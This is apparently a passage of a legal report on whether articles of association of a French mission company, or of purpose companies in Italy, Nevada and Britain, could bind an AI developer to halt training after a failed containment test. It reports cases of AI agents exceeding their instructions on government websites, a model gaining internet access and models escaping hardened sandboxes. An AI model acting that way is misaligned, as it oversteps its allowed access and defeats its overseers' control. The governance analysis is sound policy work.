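Showing a loss is the bigger problem, because companies often break their promises to make money. Suppose a chemicals company's articles forbid it to sell a certain pesticide, but its managers sell it anyway and make a €10 million profit for the company. To claim damages on the company's behalf, somebody would have to show that the sales had cost it more than they earned, perhaps by driving away other customers. Desbarats tentatively suggests a fall in the company's value as a possible loss, and thinks an outside certifier's findings could help with the proof.

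The company is unlikely to sue its managers while they are still running it. A shareholder can bring the claim on the company's behalf (*action ut singuli*), but the shareholder pays the costs of the case and any damages go to the company. If a shareholder with 1 per cent of the chemicals company won €1 million for it, the value of that holding would rise by about €10,000, which might not cover the lawyers' fees. Desbarats reports that such actions have had little success, largely because of their cost.

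Outsiders can claim for their own losses, but to sue a director personally they must show a fault that was intentional, particularly serious and incompatible with the normal exercise of the director's duties. Desbarats also considers claims against the company, for instance by employees whose welfare was part of the mission, or over damage to an environment the company had promised to protect. A customer who bought from a company because it falsely claimed to be a mission company might be able to cancel the contract for mistake or fraud. The customer would get a refund, but the company could keep selling to others.

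A mission can also protect managers who give up profit. Bouteille describes how the head of CAMIF, a French retailer whose articles committed it to products that benefit people and the planet, refused to take part in the Black Friday sales. When accused of mismanagement, he argued that taking part would have gone against the company's purpose and mission. Bouteille cites no judgment in the dispute, but the argument is sensible. A director can point to the articles to justify giving up profit more easily than a claimant can prove that a profitable breach caused a loss.

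Shareholders do not need a court to dismiss managers who ignore the mission. A breach could count as good cause, which might help the company if a dismissed manager claimed compensation. But shareholders who are happy with the extra profit from a breach have little reason to dismiss the managers responsible.

### Annulling the decision

Annulment cancels the decision itself, and the claimant does not have to prove that the company suffered a financial loss. It would therefore suit a breach of the mission better than damages would, but French law now largely rules it out for breaches of the articles.

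In 2010, the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and commercial cases, had already held that a breach of a company's articles does not make a decision void, unless a mandatory legal rule allowed the articles to adapt it and they had done so (quoted in Hiez, 2025, *Les incidences en droit coopératif de la réforme des nullités*).

In March 2023 the court was more willing to allow annulment in the case of the *société par actions simplifiée* (SAS), or simplified company. Shareholders in an SAS have great freedom to write their own rules, but the company cannot list its shares on a stock exchange. The Conseil d'État's *Note sur la simplification du régime des nullités en droit des sociétés* (2024) explains that the ruling, known as *Larzul*, concerned clauses on decisions that shareholders must take collectively. The ruling allowed any interested person to ask a court to annul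 a decision that breached such a clause, if the breach was likely to have affected the result.

The government then used powers delegated by Parliament to replace these rules with an ordinance, the Ministère de la Justice's *Ordonnance no 2025-229 du 12 mars 2025* (2025), which has applied since 1 October 2025. Under Article 1844-10 of the Civil Code, a breach of a company's articles is now not a ground for annulment unless a law provides otherwise. The government's bill to ratify the ordinance, the Sénat's *Projet de loi ratifiant l'ordonnance n° 2025-229 du 12 mars 2025*, made no changes to it.

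A court is therefore unlikely to annul a decision by a public limited company such as Danone because it contradicts the company's mission. Hiez reports that most scholars think the exception from 2010 survives, but he argues that it does not apply where the law leaves the whole content of a rule to the articles of association. The same reasoning probably applies to mission objectives, since article L. 210-10 lets the company choose their content.

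### The exception for simplified companies

An SAS can choose a stricter regime. The ordinance added article L. 227-20-1 to the Commercial Code, which allows an SAS's articles of association to provide that decisions breaching them are void. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government on legislation, wanted to limit this option to clauses on how a company takes decisions or who sits on its management bodies. The final text contains no such limit, so it seems to let an SAS apply the option to a mission objective too.

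The founders have to write this into the articles expressly. According to Hiez, it is unclear whether older SAS articles with no such clause still benefit from the *Larzul* ruling. The ordinance repealed the sentence the court had relied on.

Even with the right clause, annulment is not automatic. The new article 1844-12-1 of the Civil Code sets three conditions, all of which the claimant's case must satisfy:

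1. The breach harmed the claimant by damaging an interest that the rule protects.
2. The breach influenced the outcome of the decision.
3. On the day of the ruling, the consequences of annulment for the company are not excessive compared with the damage to the protected interest.

The first condition could be hard to meet when a mission is meant to benefit the public. A shareholder may have trouble showing that pollution of a river harmed them personally. People who live by the river could show harm more easily, but article L. 227-20-1 does not specify whether outsiders may use the clause. The old SAS rule expressly allowed any interested person to sue.

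The second condition was written for faulty procedures, such as a vote that wrongly excluded someone but would have ended the same way without the mistake. CREDA (2026), a business-law research centre at the Paris chamber of commerce, reports that the Cour de cassation recently applied a similar test to an SAS even under the old law. The condition is harder to apply when the problem is the content of the decision. If an SAS has promised never to sell a pesticide and its president decides to sell it, the decision is itself the breach, and a judge would probably have to find the condition satisfied.

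The third condition brings the company's financial interest back into the case. The more money a forbidden decision brings in, the more its annulment costs, and the more easily the company can call that cost excessive. The judge must weigh that cost against the damage to the interest the mission protects, so a serious danger to the public could still outweigh a large profit. But no ruling shows how judges would do this.

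Hiez notes that the legal scholar Caroline Coupet sees some doubt about whether the three conditions apply to clauses in SAS articles. They probably do, because article L. 227-20-1 refers to the group of Civil Code provisions that contains them. Hiez also warns that a sanction that depends on such conditions deters less, which weakens the underlying rule.

A claimant also has only two years to sue, down from three, counted from the day the ground for annulment arises. The verifier's checks are so far apart that a claimant who waited for the next opinion before suing could easily be too late.

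A judge who annuls a decision can postpone the annulment's effects if undoing what has already happened would do manifestly excessive harm to the company. This may be reasonable when hundreds of later transactions depend on the decision, but it means a claimant who wins might not have the earlier situation restored.

### Why the articles do not bind a company's customers

A court can annul a company's internal decision without necessarily cancelling the contracts that followed from it. The Conseil d'État described the "company decisions" covered by the reform as unilateral acts of the company's own bodies, and a contract needs a second party. Neither the company nor its shareholders can rely on the nullity of a decision against an outsider who acted in good faith.

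French law similarly protects outsiders when a manager exceeds limits in the articles. According to a teaching text from UNJF, a French online law school, article L. 227-6 of the Commercial Code gives the president of an SAS the widest powers to act in the company's name within its stated line of business, and makes restrictions on those powers in the articles ineffective against outsiders. If the articles require the committee's consent for every sale above €1 million and the president sells for €2 million without asking, the buyer can still insist on delivery.

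The rule exists because trade would be slow and risky if every customer had to study a supplier's articles before signing. The company is better placed to control its own president, and it can dismiss or sue a president who disobeys. But the rule also means that a deal can remain binding even when everyone agrees that the company's mission forbade it.

The protection works in one direction only. The company cannot use its articles against an outsider, but the Cour de cassation has allowed outsiders to use them against the company. Desbarats gives several examples:

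- In 2012 an employee successfully challenged a dismissal because the articles required the shareholders to authorise dismissals first.
- In February 2018 the court accepted that an outsider could object to a manager's lawsuit because the shareholders had not authorised it as the articles required.
- In June 2018 it held that an outsider could rely on a breach of the articles to have an act annulled when a manager had exceeded his or her powers.

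Desbarats argues from these rulings that if a raison d'être counts as a limit on managers' powers, employees and other affected people should be able to ask a court to annul an act that breaches it. That would be a powerful remedy, but it depends on a generous reading. The first two rulings concerned clauses that required a particular body's approval, which is easy to check, whereas a purpose such as "contribute to ecological transition" does not specify which contracts a manager may sign.

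Companies can also protect themselves in advance with a clause preventing outsiders from relying on a breach of the articles. Desbarats cites a 2013 ruling that accepted such a clause. Her article appeared four years before the nullity reform. The new rule may not affect cases about a manager's lack of authority, which raise a somewhat different question from whether a company's decision is valid, but a company would certainly argue that it does.

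### Stopping the act in time

The remaining possibility is to ask a judge for an urgent order (*référé*) before the damage occurs. Under the general rules of French civil procedure, the judge can order protective measures to prevent imminent harm or to end a manifestly unlawful disturbance. This would be the most useful remedy when a company has promised not to do something irreversible, such as release a dangerous AI model.

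Nobody can confidently predict how judges would apply these rules to a mission. CREDA (2026) explains that urgent proceedings are well established in some company disputes, including requests for a court-appointed administrator. The law is much less settled outside those and a few other situations. A court would also rarely appoint an administrator over a broken mission, because the company must be unable to function normally and face imminent danger, and a company that is breaking its mission may still be running normally and very profitably.

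The applicant would probably have to persuade the judge that a breach of the articles is manifestly unlawful. The company could reply that Parliament created a special urgent procedure for missions in article L. 210-11 and limited it to removing the title "société à mission". It could add that since 2025 a breach of the articles does not normally make a decision void. But neither rule makes the breach lawful, and directors remain liable for it. A judge might therefore suspend an act that clearly breaks a precise clause, especially if the harm would be serious and permanent. A breach of an objective as broad as Danone's would almost never be clear enough.

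The applicant also has to learn of the plan early enough to go to court. Members of the mission committee may know of it from the company's documents, but article L. 210-10 does not give the committee a right to sue. A member who wanted to stop the company would probably have to apply in their own name, pay for a lawyer and convince the judge that a committee member has a sufficient interest in the case.

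## Would a duty to stop AI training hold in a French mission company?

Nobody appears to have proposed writing a stop obligation into the articles of a French mission company. Neither Mistral AI, France's best-known AI developer, nor any other large French developer appears to have the status. Some of the 2,600 or so mission companies may well build AI products, but the French rules have never been applied to a promise to halt training, so any account of how they would work is a prediction.

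There is better evidence on what a halt looks like, because OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their training in 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The company cited a cyberattack on the start-up Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's own systems, and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety policy.

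OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. The pause began after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

The public learned late about OpenAI's training pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dated the decision to the hours after OpenAI disclosed, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. If the pause really began on the 20th, it was almost half over before the public knew. News of the restart took longer. On 23 October, three weeks after the pause had ended, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

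Anthropic's delay was longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) disclosed on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, which gives the dates as November to January. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

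Management made all these decisions, and none of the companies cited a duty in a founding document when explaining them. OpenAI promised in September to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, which left OpenAI to judge its own readiness. In its August statement, OpenAI relied on the Preparedness Framework, a policy it was already planning to revise. Amodei called Anthropic's measures "voluntary and unilateral", though he hoped to formalise them over time.

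In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that such commitments are unreliable by design, however sincere the people who make them. He writes that voluntary principles "persist until they become inconvenient". His example is OpenAI, which described advertising as incompatible with trustworthy AI for two years before announcing personalised ads in January 2026.

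The pauses are some evidence against him, because they were inconvenient. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, and Anthropic gave up six weeks in a race where, by Amodei's account, American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. But the pauses were short, and the managers who began them could end them at any time. Amodei goes further in one aside, writing that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". That is close to a stop obligation, but it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and a new leader might believe something else.

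### Drafting the clause

Suppose a French developer's articles state, as an objective, that the company will not continue training a model that has failed a containment test until the model passes. A named outside laboratory runs the test, which measures whether the model can break out of a sealed computer environment without help. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company used its strongest models to attack its own training environment, they found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines.

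The founders would first have to define "training". OpenAI's August pause stopped reinforcement learning on some models but let smaller-scale training and evaluations continue. Its September pause stopped evaluations as well, and Anthropic's delay applied to pretraining. A clause that mentioned only pretraining would still allow reinforcement learning, where OpenAI saw the danger. Banning every use of the failed model would also prevent the experiments needed to make it safe.

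They would also have to decide what triggers the clause. As far as the companies have explained, none of the 2026 pauses followed a failed test of this kind. OpenAI acted in August on preliminary evidence, and in September after a model had actually got onto the internet. Anthropic acted without any incident. These managers were free to act on suspicion, and they stopped sooner than the clause would have required. It would work as a minimum for less cautious managers.

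A stricter clause could make stopping the default. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If the articles contained that rule, somebody would still have to judge whether the documentation was good enough. OpenAI treats full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. New managers could always declare the documentation adequate, which would be easier than calling a failed test a pass.

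They might avoid taking the test, though. The articles would have to schedule it, perhaps every four weeks during a run, and treat a missed test as a failed one.

### A failed test at a listed company

The hypothetical developer whose reporting calendar was worked out earlier has 200 employees, holds its annual meeting each May and received a favourable first opinion from its verifier on 30 June 2028. It is assumed here to be a listed public limited company. On Monday 10 July 2028, the laboratory reports that the newest model has failed its test. The managers think the test is flawed, the board agrees, and the training run continues with ten weeks left.

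The time limits for shareholders come from Chambers' *Shareholders’ Rights & Shareholder Activism 2025* (2025), a guide for practitioners.

| Date | Time since the failed test | What happens, or could happen |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2028 | 1 week | The mission committee, if it has heard about the test, asks for the results. Shareholders with 5 per cent of the votes ask the board to call a meeting, and send it written questions |
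| 21 July | 11 days | A pause as long as OpenAI's in September 2026 would be over |
| 17 August | More than 5 weeks | If the board has not answered the questions satisfactorily, shareholders with 5 per cent of the capital can ask a court to appoint an expert |
| 21 August | 6 weeks | A delay of Anthropic's minimum length would be over. Shareholders could meet, if the board had agreed at once on 17 July |
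| 18 September | 10 weeks | The training run ends |
| May 2029 | 10 months | The committee presents its annual report |
| 30 June 2030 | Almost 24 months | The verifier has to complete its second check by this date |

The mission committee is the only one of these bodies that could plausibly help in the first two weeks. It can demand the test results and ask the managers why they are continuing the training run, and some managers would reconsider. But the law sets no deadline for the company to hand over documents, and training would continue in the meantime.

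The date of 21 August for the shareholders' meeting is optimistic. A listed company has to publish notice at least 35 days ahead, so a board that had just defied the articles would have to call a meeting about its own breach within hours. If the board refuses, shareholders must go to court and show a pressing need. Chambers reports that a court turned down shareholders with more than 40 per cent of the votes in the media group Lagardère because they could raise their concerns at the annual meeting.

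Even if the shareholders met, they could not vote to stop the training. French law gives only the board the power to run a public limited company, and judges enforce this strictly. The commercial court in Nanterre held that shareholders could not even vote on an advisory resolution to separate the roles of chairman and chief executive. The shareholders could dismiss the directors and elect others who promised to halt the training, but by then the run would have four weeks left.

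The court-appointed expert would be slower still. Judges appoint one only if there is reason to suspect mismanagement or harm to the company's interest, and the expert may examine only particular acts of management. Continuing a training run that the articles forbid might qualify. The expert's report would arrive after the model was finished, but it could help somebody sue the directors.

That leaves the verifier, whose adverse opinion would let anyone with an interest ask a court to remove the company's title. If the verifier took all the time the law allows, it would check 720 days after the failed test, far longer than a pause of 11 days or six weeks. By then the model would have been finished for 21 months, and the company might have been selling it for most of that time. A precise clause would at least make an adverse opinion likely, but a company that lost the title could keep selling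 the model.

An urgent court order is the only formal remedy that could arrive before 18 September. A failed test makes a breach much easier to show than under an objective like Danone's, but a judge might still not grant the order.

OpenAI's internal rules work on a much shorter timescale. Under the system it described in August, a monitor that detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts staff. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. A stop needed within hours depends on people who are on duty and have the authority to order it. The committee and the verifier could check afterwards whether such a system existed and whether managers had followed it.

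### The same failure at a simplified company

An SAS, a simplified company whose shares cannot trade on a stock exchange, is a better choice for a founder who wants a stronger clause. Its articles can divide decisions between managers and shareholders almost freely, and can give certain categories of shareholders a veto.

Suppose the developer is an SAS whose articles contain the same objective and two more provisions. The first creates a special class of share, held by an association of outside scientists, and requires the association's consent before the company continues training a model that has failed the test. The second is the optional clause that voids decisions made in breach of the articles.

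The founders could try to give the veto to the mission committee instead, but the law may confine the committee to monitoring. A veto attached to preference shares avoids this problem. It is also hard to remove, because changing the rights of preference shares generally requires their holders' consent in a separate vote. The Cour de cassation does not let a minority of shareholders adopt collective decisions, but the veto would only let the association block them.

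On Monday 10 July the laboratory sends the result to the company and the association at the same time, as the articles require. By Wednesday the association has refused its consent. If the managers obey, training stops two days after the failed test, without waiting for a report, a meeting or a judge.

If they carry on, the association has a much better case than anyone at the listed company had. It knows about the breach because it was there. It can show the judge that consent was missing, which is easier to prove than a breach of the company's purpose, and the judge does not have to decide whether the model is dangerous. The judge could conceivably issue an urgent order before the end of July.

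Annulment would also be more promising, because the association could argue that the company ignored the association's right to refuse, and that respecting this right would have led to the opposite decision. It is still hard to predict whether a judge would find the cost to the company excessive. The company would put a figure on its wasted computing time and lost lead, and the association would have to ask the judge to weigh that figure against a danger that might never materialise.

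The design has other weak points, and careful drafting deals with only some of them:

- A court annuls decisions, and managers who let a run continue may not have taken one. The articles could make every authorisation to train lapse when a model fails the test, so that going on requires a new decision.
- An ordinary lawsuit would probably outlast the ten weeks, and annulling the decision does not untrain the model. The articles would have to state what the company must do with a model it trained in breach, such as locking it away or deleting it.
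- The company's contract with its data centre stays valid if the data centre acted in good faith. The company would have to pay for computers it could not use, which also strengthens its argument that annulment costs too much.
- The articles bind only the company that has them. A parent or a sister company abroad could train the model, unless it had accepted the same clause.

Founders might also put the veto in a confidential shareholders' agreement. Chambers notes that private French companies tend to keep their articles short and put as much as possible into such an agreement. Putting a stop obligation there would be a mistake, because the verifier checks only the objectives in the articles, and an agreement generally binds only the people who signed it.

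The arrangement would be hardest to keep if the developer wanted to list its shares. A listed French company has to be either an ordinary public limited company or a partnership limited by shares (*société en commandite par actions*), a form with two kinds of member that companies once used against hostile takeovers and now rarely choose. An ordinary public limited company has very little freedom to set its own governance rules, so the veto would probably not survive the conversion in its old form, and the nullity clause would go too. Since 2024, companies have been able to give some shareholders multiple votes when they list, which could keep a safety-minded founder in control for a while, but the law requires those extra votes to expire. The strongest French version of a stop obligation is therefore available only until the company lists, which is also when investors like Danone's could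 start buying shares.

The association could refuse to agree to the listing unless it got something in return. Investors would know that from the start, and some would not invest in a company that a group of scientists could keep off the stock exchange.

### When the managers obey and the investors object

In both versions so far, the managers broke the clause. The removal of Danone's chief executive points to a different danger, that managers could follow the clause and lose their jobs.

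Suppose the chief executive of the listed developer halts the run on 10 July. Probably nothing happens for a few weeks. Faber was dismissed nearly four months after Bluebell's letter and eight weeks after the first press report of its campaign. A pause of 11 days, or even six weeks, could be over before investors had organised themselves. The pauses of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how investors would react to a stop that lasted until a model passed a test, which could take a year or never happen.

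Once the investors objected, they would not need to mention the clause. They could complain about a falling share price, poor execution and a chairman with too much power, much as Danone's critics did, and some of those complaints might be true. The board could then dismiss the chief executive at a single meeting, as Danone's did.

The new leaders would then decide whether the condition in the articles was still met. They could order another test, commission a second laboratory to criticise the first, or change the model slightly and call it a new one. None of this requires a shareholder vote, and some of it could be reasonable, since safety tests produce false alarms. Danone's new leaders had even more freedom because the company's objectives were so broad.

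A precise clause would leave less room for this, and the new leaders might eventually prefer to repeal it. In a listed company, that takes 35 days' notice and two thirds of the votes. So if the board respected the articles, the clause would guarantee a stop of at least five weeks, which is longer than OpenAI's pause in September 2026 and slightly shorter than Anthropic's. An unlisted public limited company needs only 15 days' notice. An SAS can skip the notice if every shareholder agrees, but in the example the association is a shareholder, so it would have to agree too.

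The developer's new leaders could argue for repeal in good faith. Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. The new leaders could similarly argue that a long halt would hand the lead to a less careful competitor and leave the world in more danger. That argument would be legally irrelevant under a clause with no exceptions, but shareholders would take it seriously at a meeting, and they would also make money by accepting it.

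Danone never faced a duty to stop like this one, and it could pursue all its objectives while selling yogurt, water and baby food. A comparable clause in its articles would have required it to shut down its baby food business worldwide until an outside laboratory was satisfied. Investors turned on Faber over a far smaller loss of profit, so it is hard to imagine them tolerating such a shutdown. Shareholders approved Danone's mission almost unanimously, but that does not suggest they would accept a clause of this sort, because the mission required them to give up nothing definite.

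The comparison is unfair to AI developers in one respect, because a developer that stops training can keep selling the models it already has. Its revenue falls later, as rivals release better models. That delay might give a chief executive time to fix the problem before investors lose patience.

### What the status would still add

Even with these weaknesses, a stop obligation in a mission company's articles would improve on what developers offered in 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions" to slow down. A clause with a named test would be more predictable than a chief executive's judgment, and partly verifiable because an outside body would check it. During the 2026 pauses, the public relied mostly on what the companies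 chose to announce, sometimes weeks late.

An adverse opinion would be published too late to stop a training run, as the timetable shows, but it could still influence the next one. A developer that expects such an opinion in two years has to consider how its customers, staff and the government will react.

The mission committee's right to documents may be more useful than its annual report. Amodei describes how Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get much the same access as employees. They would see far more of a training run than a committee that reads documents a few times a year. But Anthropic gives this access voluntarily, whereas the law requires a mission company, for as long as it keeps that status, to give its committee the documents it needs. A developer could combine the two by appointing an evaluator to the committee, so that at least one member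 understood the test results.

The clause would also give a chief executive who wanted to stop training an answer if shareholders sued over the lost profit, like the one CAMIF's head gave over Black Friday. That answer would be less useful in France than in a country where directors must maximise shareholder value, and it would not prevent the executive's dismissal. The clause might matter more inside the company, because a manager who can point to a rule does not have to persuade colleagues in the middle of an expensive training run that a particular result is worth stopping for.

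Finally, the articles would make it harder to drop the promise quietly. Anthropic's management was able to loosen the company's safety policy in February 2026 without asking its shareholders. The managers of a listed mission company would have to announce a proposed repeal five weeks ahead and defend it at a shareholder meeting that the company must broadcast live. Shareholders with just over a third of the votes cast could block the repeal. In a young company, a founder, a group of employees and a few patient investors might together hold that many votes, though their share would shrink with each new round of fundraising.

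Abiri would probably regard this as a private solution to a public problem. He argues that decisions this important belong to legislatures, treaties and democratic publics, and should not depend on one chief executive's moral fortitude. A stop obligation in the articles would make such decisions depend on the shareholders instead, and it would bind one developer while its competitors kept training.

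## What do purpose-company laws in other places add?

A stop obligation in a French mission company would depend on shareholders who can repeal it and on checks that usually come too late. In Italy, by contrast, a public authority can fine the company, and in Britain a regulator can replace the company's directors. Nevada has no such authority or regulator, and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, adopted Nevada's purpose-company form and later dropped it.

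Ventura (2023), in *New trends in legal frameworks for purpose-driven companies*, argues that lawmakers stepped in because voluntary standards had proved inadequate. The resulting laws differ greatly in strictness.

| | France: mission company | Italy: *società benefit* | Nevada: benefit corporation | Britain: community interest company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who monitors | Mission committee and independent verifier | A person the company chooses, and the competition authority | The company, in a yearly report | A public regulator |
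| Who can sue | Anyone with an interest, over the title; shareholders, over losses | Shareholders, over losses; the authority can impose fines itself | Stockholders and directors, on the company's behalf | The regulator or a shareholder, on the company's behalf |
| Who can remove the leaders | Shareholders and the board | Shareholders and the board | Stockholders and the board | Shareholders, the board and the regulator |
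| How the status ends | Shareholders amend the articles, or a court removes the title | Shareholders amend the articles | Stockholders amend the articles | The company becomes a charity or a registered society, or dissolves |

### Italy's competition authority

Italy created the *società benefit* in a law of 28 December 2015. An ordinary company can take the status by writing one or more purposes of common benefit into its articles. Its directors must then balance those purposes against the interests of shareholders and of the people the business affects, much as the directors of a Delaware PBC must. This duty fits poorly with a stop obligation, which is meant to apply without any balancing. An Italian court might treat even a strict stop clause as one interest to weigh among several.

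In Italy, the company picks the person responsible for its purposes, who can be one of its own managers. It publishes a yearly report that measures its impact against an outside standard, but it can apply the standard itself. Italian law has no equivalent of the French verifier and doesn't guarantee employees a role in the monitoring.

Italy adds enforcement by its competition authority, AGCM. Under the 2015 law, a società benefit that fails to pursue its purposes is subject to the rules on misleading advertising and unfair treatment of consumers, which AGCM enforces. AGCM can open a case on its own initiative and demand documents, so nobody has to prove a personal interest or a financial loss, which a French court would require.

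AGCM has used its powers against at least one such company, the poultry producer Fileni. AGCM's *Povvedimento AGCOM 16 gennaio 2024 n. 31025* (2024) identifies Fileni as a società benefit and records three extensions of the case, in July, October and December 2023, partly to assess Fileni's proposed commitments. According to the law firm note RPLT's *Green claims, sustainability, and misleading messages*, the authority accepted that Fileni had acted correctly on one of the two disputed points. On the other, it found a deceptive practice concerning sustainability, rejected the commitments and fined Fileni €100,000. It considered Fileni's benefit status among other factors.

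So the status can usefully make a company's green claims riskier, but the case was about what Fileni told its customers. If an Italian AI developer advertised that it never released models that failed a safety test, and then released one, AGCM would have a similar case. If the developer secretly continued a forbidden training run, AGCM would find it harder to identify anyone who had been misled. The 2015 law can be read as making the failure itself punishable, but the existing rules it applies were written for dealings with customers and competitors.

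The authority was also slow. It reached a decision six months after the first extension, and the training run in the earlier example had only ten weeks left. The fine wouldn't worry a large developer either. The normal maximum for an unfair commercial practice in Italy is €10 million. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing, so a company of that size would bring in €10 million of revenue in less than two hours.

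AGCM can order a company to stop a misleading practice, and in urgent cases it can do so provisionally. The developer could probably comply by withdrawing the claim and leaving the model on sale. AGCM has no power to dismiss the directors or take away the company's purpose-company status.

### How xAI gave up its status in Nevada

Musk started xAI in 2023 and incorporated it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, which news reports often call a PBC, Delaware's term. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* gives xAI's purpose as having a "material positive impact" on society and the environment overall. That is the standard definition of public benefit in American laws of this type. A company in any industry could have used the same wording, and it did not commit xAI to anything specific about AI.

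The Decoder also reports that Nevada requires an outsider to assess the company each year and the company to publish a report. This may overstate the requirement, because such laws generally let the company assess itself, as long as it uses an outside standard.

MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites a CNBC report that xAI ended its benefit status in May 2024, according to records from Nevada's secretary of state. xAI had held the status for at most 17 months. It made the change in an official filing and did not announce it publicly. The campaign group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology later found the documents, according to a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's report.

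By then at least a year had passed. In May 2025 Musk's lawyer still described xAI as a PBC in court filings against OpenAI, apparently unaware of the change, although the records had been public for twelve months.

Experts told CNBC that xAI had never published the impact reports typically expected of such a company. The campaign group accused it of using the status for publicity and then abandoning it. The filings can't prove a motive, and a company that leaves after 17 months would have had only one or two reports due. Still, xAI got favourable comparisons with OpenAI and Anthropic when it took the status, and faced no visible consequences for dropping it.

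Most American benefit corporation laws follow a model statute that requires two thirds of the votes in each class of shares to end the status. A founder and a few large investors can quickly supply those votes. If xAI had put a stop obligation in its articles, its founder and large investors could have removed it in the same filing that ended the company's benefit corporation status.

French law might not have prevented this either. An unlisted French company can also drop its mission with a shareholder vote and a filing at the registry. But under French law, xAI would have had a mission committee, or at least a mission officer, responsible for writing a report. They would have noticed that their role had ended, although the law wouldn't have required them to tell the public.

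The model statute lets a company's articles name other people who may sue if the company fails to pursue its purpose. A developer could give that right to its testing laboratory or to a university, whereas a French mission committee has no right to sue. The claimant could ask a court to order the company to act but could not recover damages from it.

Nevada also protects directors better than France does. Stockholders normally need two thirds of the voting power to remove a director mid-term, while in France a simple majority of the votes cast is enough. Nevada's rule would have given Danone's directors less to fear from a shareholder rebellion, but it would not have saved Faber, because the board dismissed him. Stockholders who lack two thirds of the votes can also still replace directors at the next election. The critics in CNBC's report complain that Nevada law shields companies from their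 shareholders. That protection could help or hurt a stop obligation, since it covers directors who ignore the promise as well as those who keep it.

### What Britain's regulator can do

The *Companies (Audit, Investigations and Community Enterprise) Act 2004* created Britain's community interest company (CIC). It is stricter than the other three forms and mostly serves social enterprises such as community centres, local transport schemes and care providers.

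Before a company can register, it must satisfy the CIC Regulator that it meets the community interest test, which means that a reasonable person might consider its activities to benefit the community or a section of it. The word "might" makes the test easy to pass. A developer of medical AI would have little trouble, and a general AI laboratory could point to cheap tutoring or scientific discoveries. The company must keep passing the test for as long as it exists and report each year on what it has done for the community.

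The regulator's powers are much more impressive than the test. It can:

- suspend or remove a director, whom the company may not then reappoint;
- appoint a director, whom the shareholders cannot remove;
- appoint a manager to take over the directors' functions, in whole or in part;
- transfer the company's property to the Official Property Holder, a member of the regulator's own staff;
- restrict the company's transactions and payments;
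- sue in the company's name, or ask a court to wind it up.

If the developer whose model failed its test on 10 July 2028 were a CIC, the regulator could forbid further payments to the data centre or install a manager with orders to end the training run. It would not need a shareholders' meeting or a court judgment first. Neither AGCM nor any French body or Nevada official has anything like this power.

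Section 41, *Conditions for exercise of supervisory powers*, allows the regulator to act only as far as necessary to maintain confidence in community interest companies. To replace directors or take control of property, the regulator must also show that the company default condition is met, for example because of misconduct or mismanagement, or because the company fails the community interest test. Defying a clear rule in the articles could well count as misconduct. If the articles left safety out, the regulator would have to argue that no reasonable person could think the company was benefiting the community, which would be very difficult while millions of people were happily using its products.

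A director whom the regulator suspends or removes can appeal to the courts, according to the official notes on *Supervision by Regulator*. Appeals against certain other decisions go to an Appeal Officer, who can reject the appeal, allow it or send the case back to the regulator to reconsider (*Community interest companies*, Part 2 of the Act).

A bigger doubt is whether the regulator would act at all. In *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog*, Preston quotes its 2022–23 report, in which the regulator said it was delighted not to have needed its investigation powers on any of 28,878 companies. With that many companies, it seems more likely that the regulator wasn't looking very hard than that they were all well behaved. The government also plans to merge it with Companies House, the companies registry, and Preston doubts that this will make regulation more robust.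 To judge a disputed containment test, an office like this would need outside experts within days.

Shareholders in a CIC also keep their own powers alongside the regulator's. They can dismiss a director by a simple majority, as they can in other British companies. A chief executive who obeyed a stop obligation could therefore lose the job much as Faber did. The regulator could intervene afterwards if the new leaders broke the rules, but the Act doesn't make it responsible for protecting a good director from the shareholders.

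### The asset lock and the dividend cap

The CIC deals with this problem indirectly, by giving shareholders less to gain from a profitable breach. Its asset lock stops the company from transferring property for less than it is worth, unless the transfer furthers its community purpose or goes to a charity or another body with a similar lock. If the company closes, shareholders get back only what they paid for their shares, and anything left after creditors and shareholders are paid goes to another asset-locked body.

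A CIC that issues shares may pay dividends, but private investors can receive at most 35 per cent of the profits available for distribution. If releasing a forbidden model earned a CIC an extra £100 million, its private investors could receive up to £35 million of that, while an ordinary company's investors could receive all of it. The cap reduces what investors would gain if the company broke its promise, but they would still gain.

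The asset lock protects the value of a CIC's property but does not restrict who can buy it. A CIC could sell a dangerous model's weights to anyone who paid the full market price and keep the proceeds, even though the model could then cause harm outside the company. A founder who wanted to prevent such a sale would have to add a rule against it to the articles.

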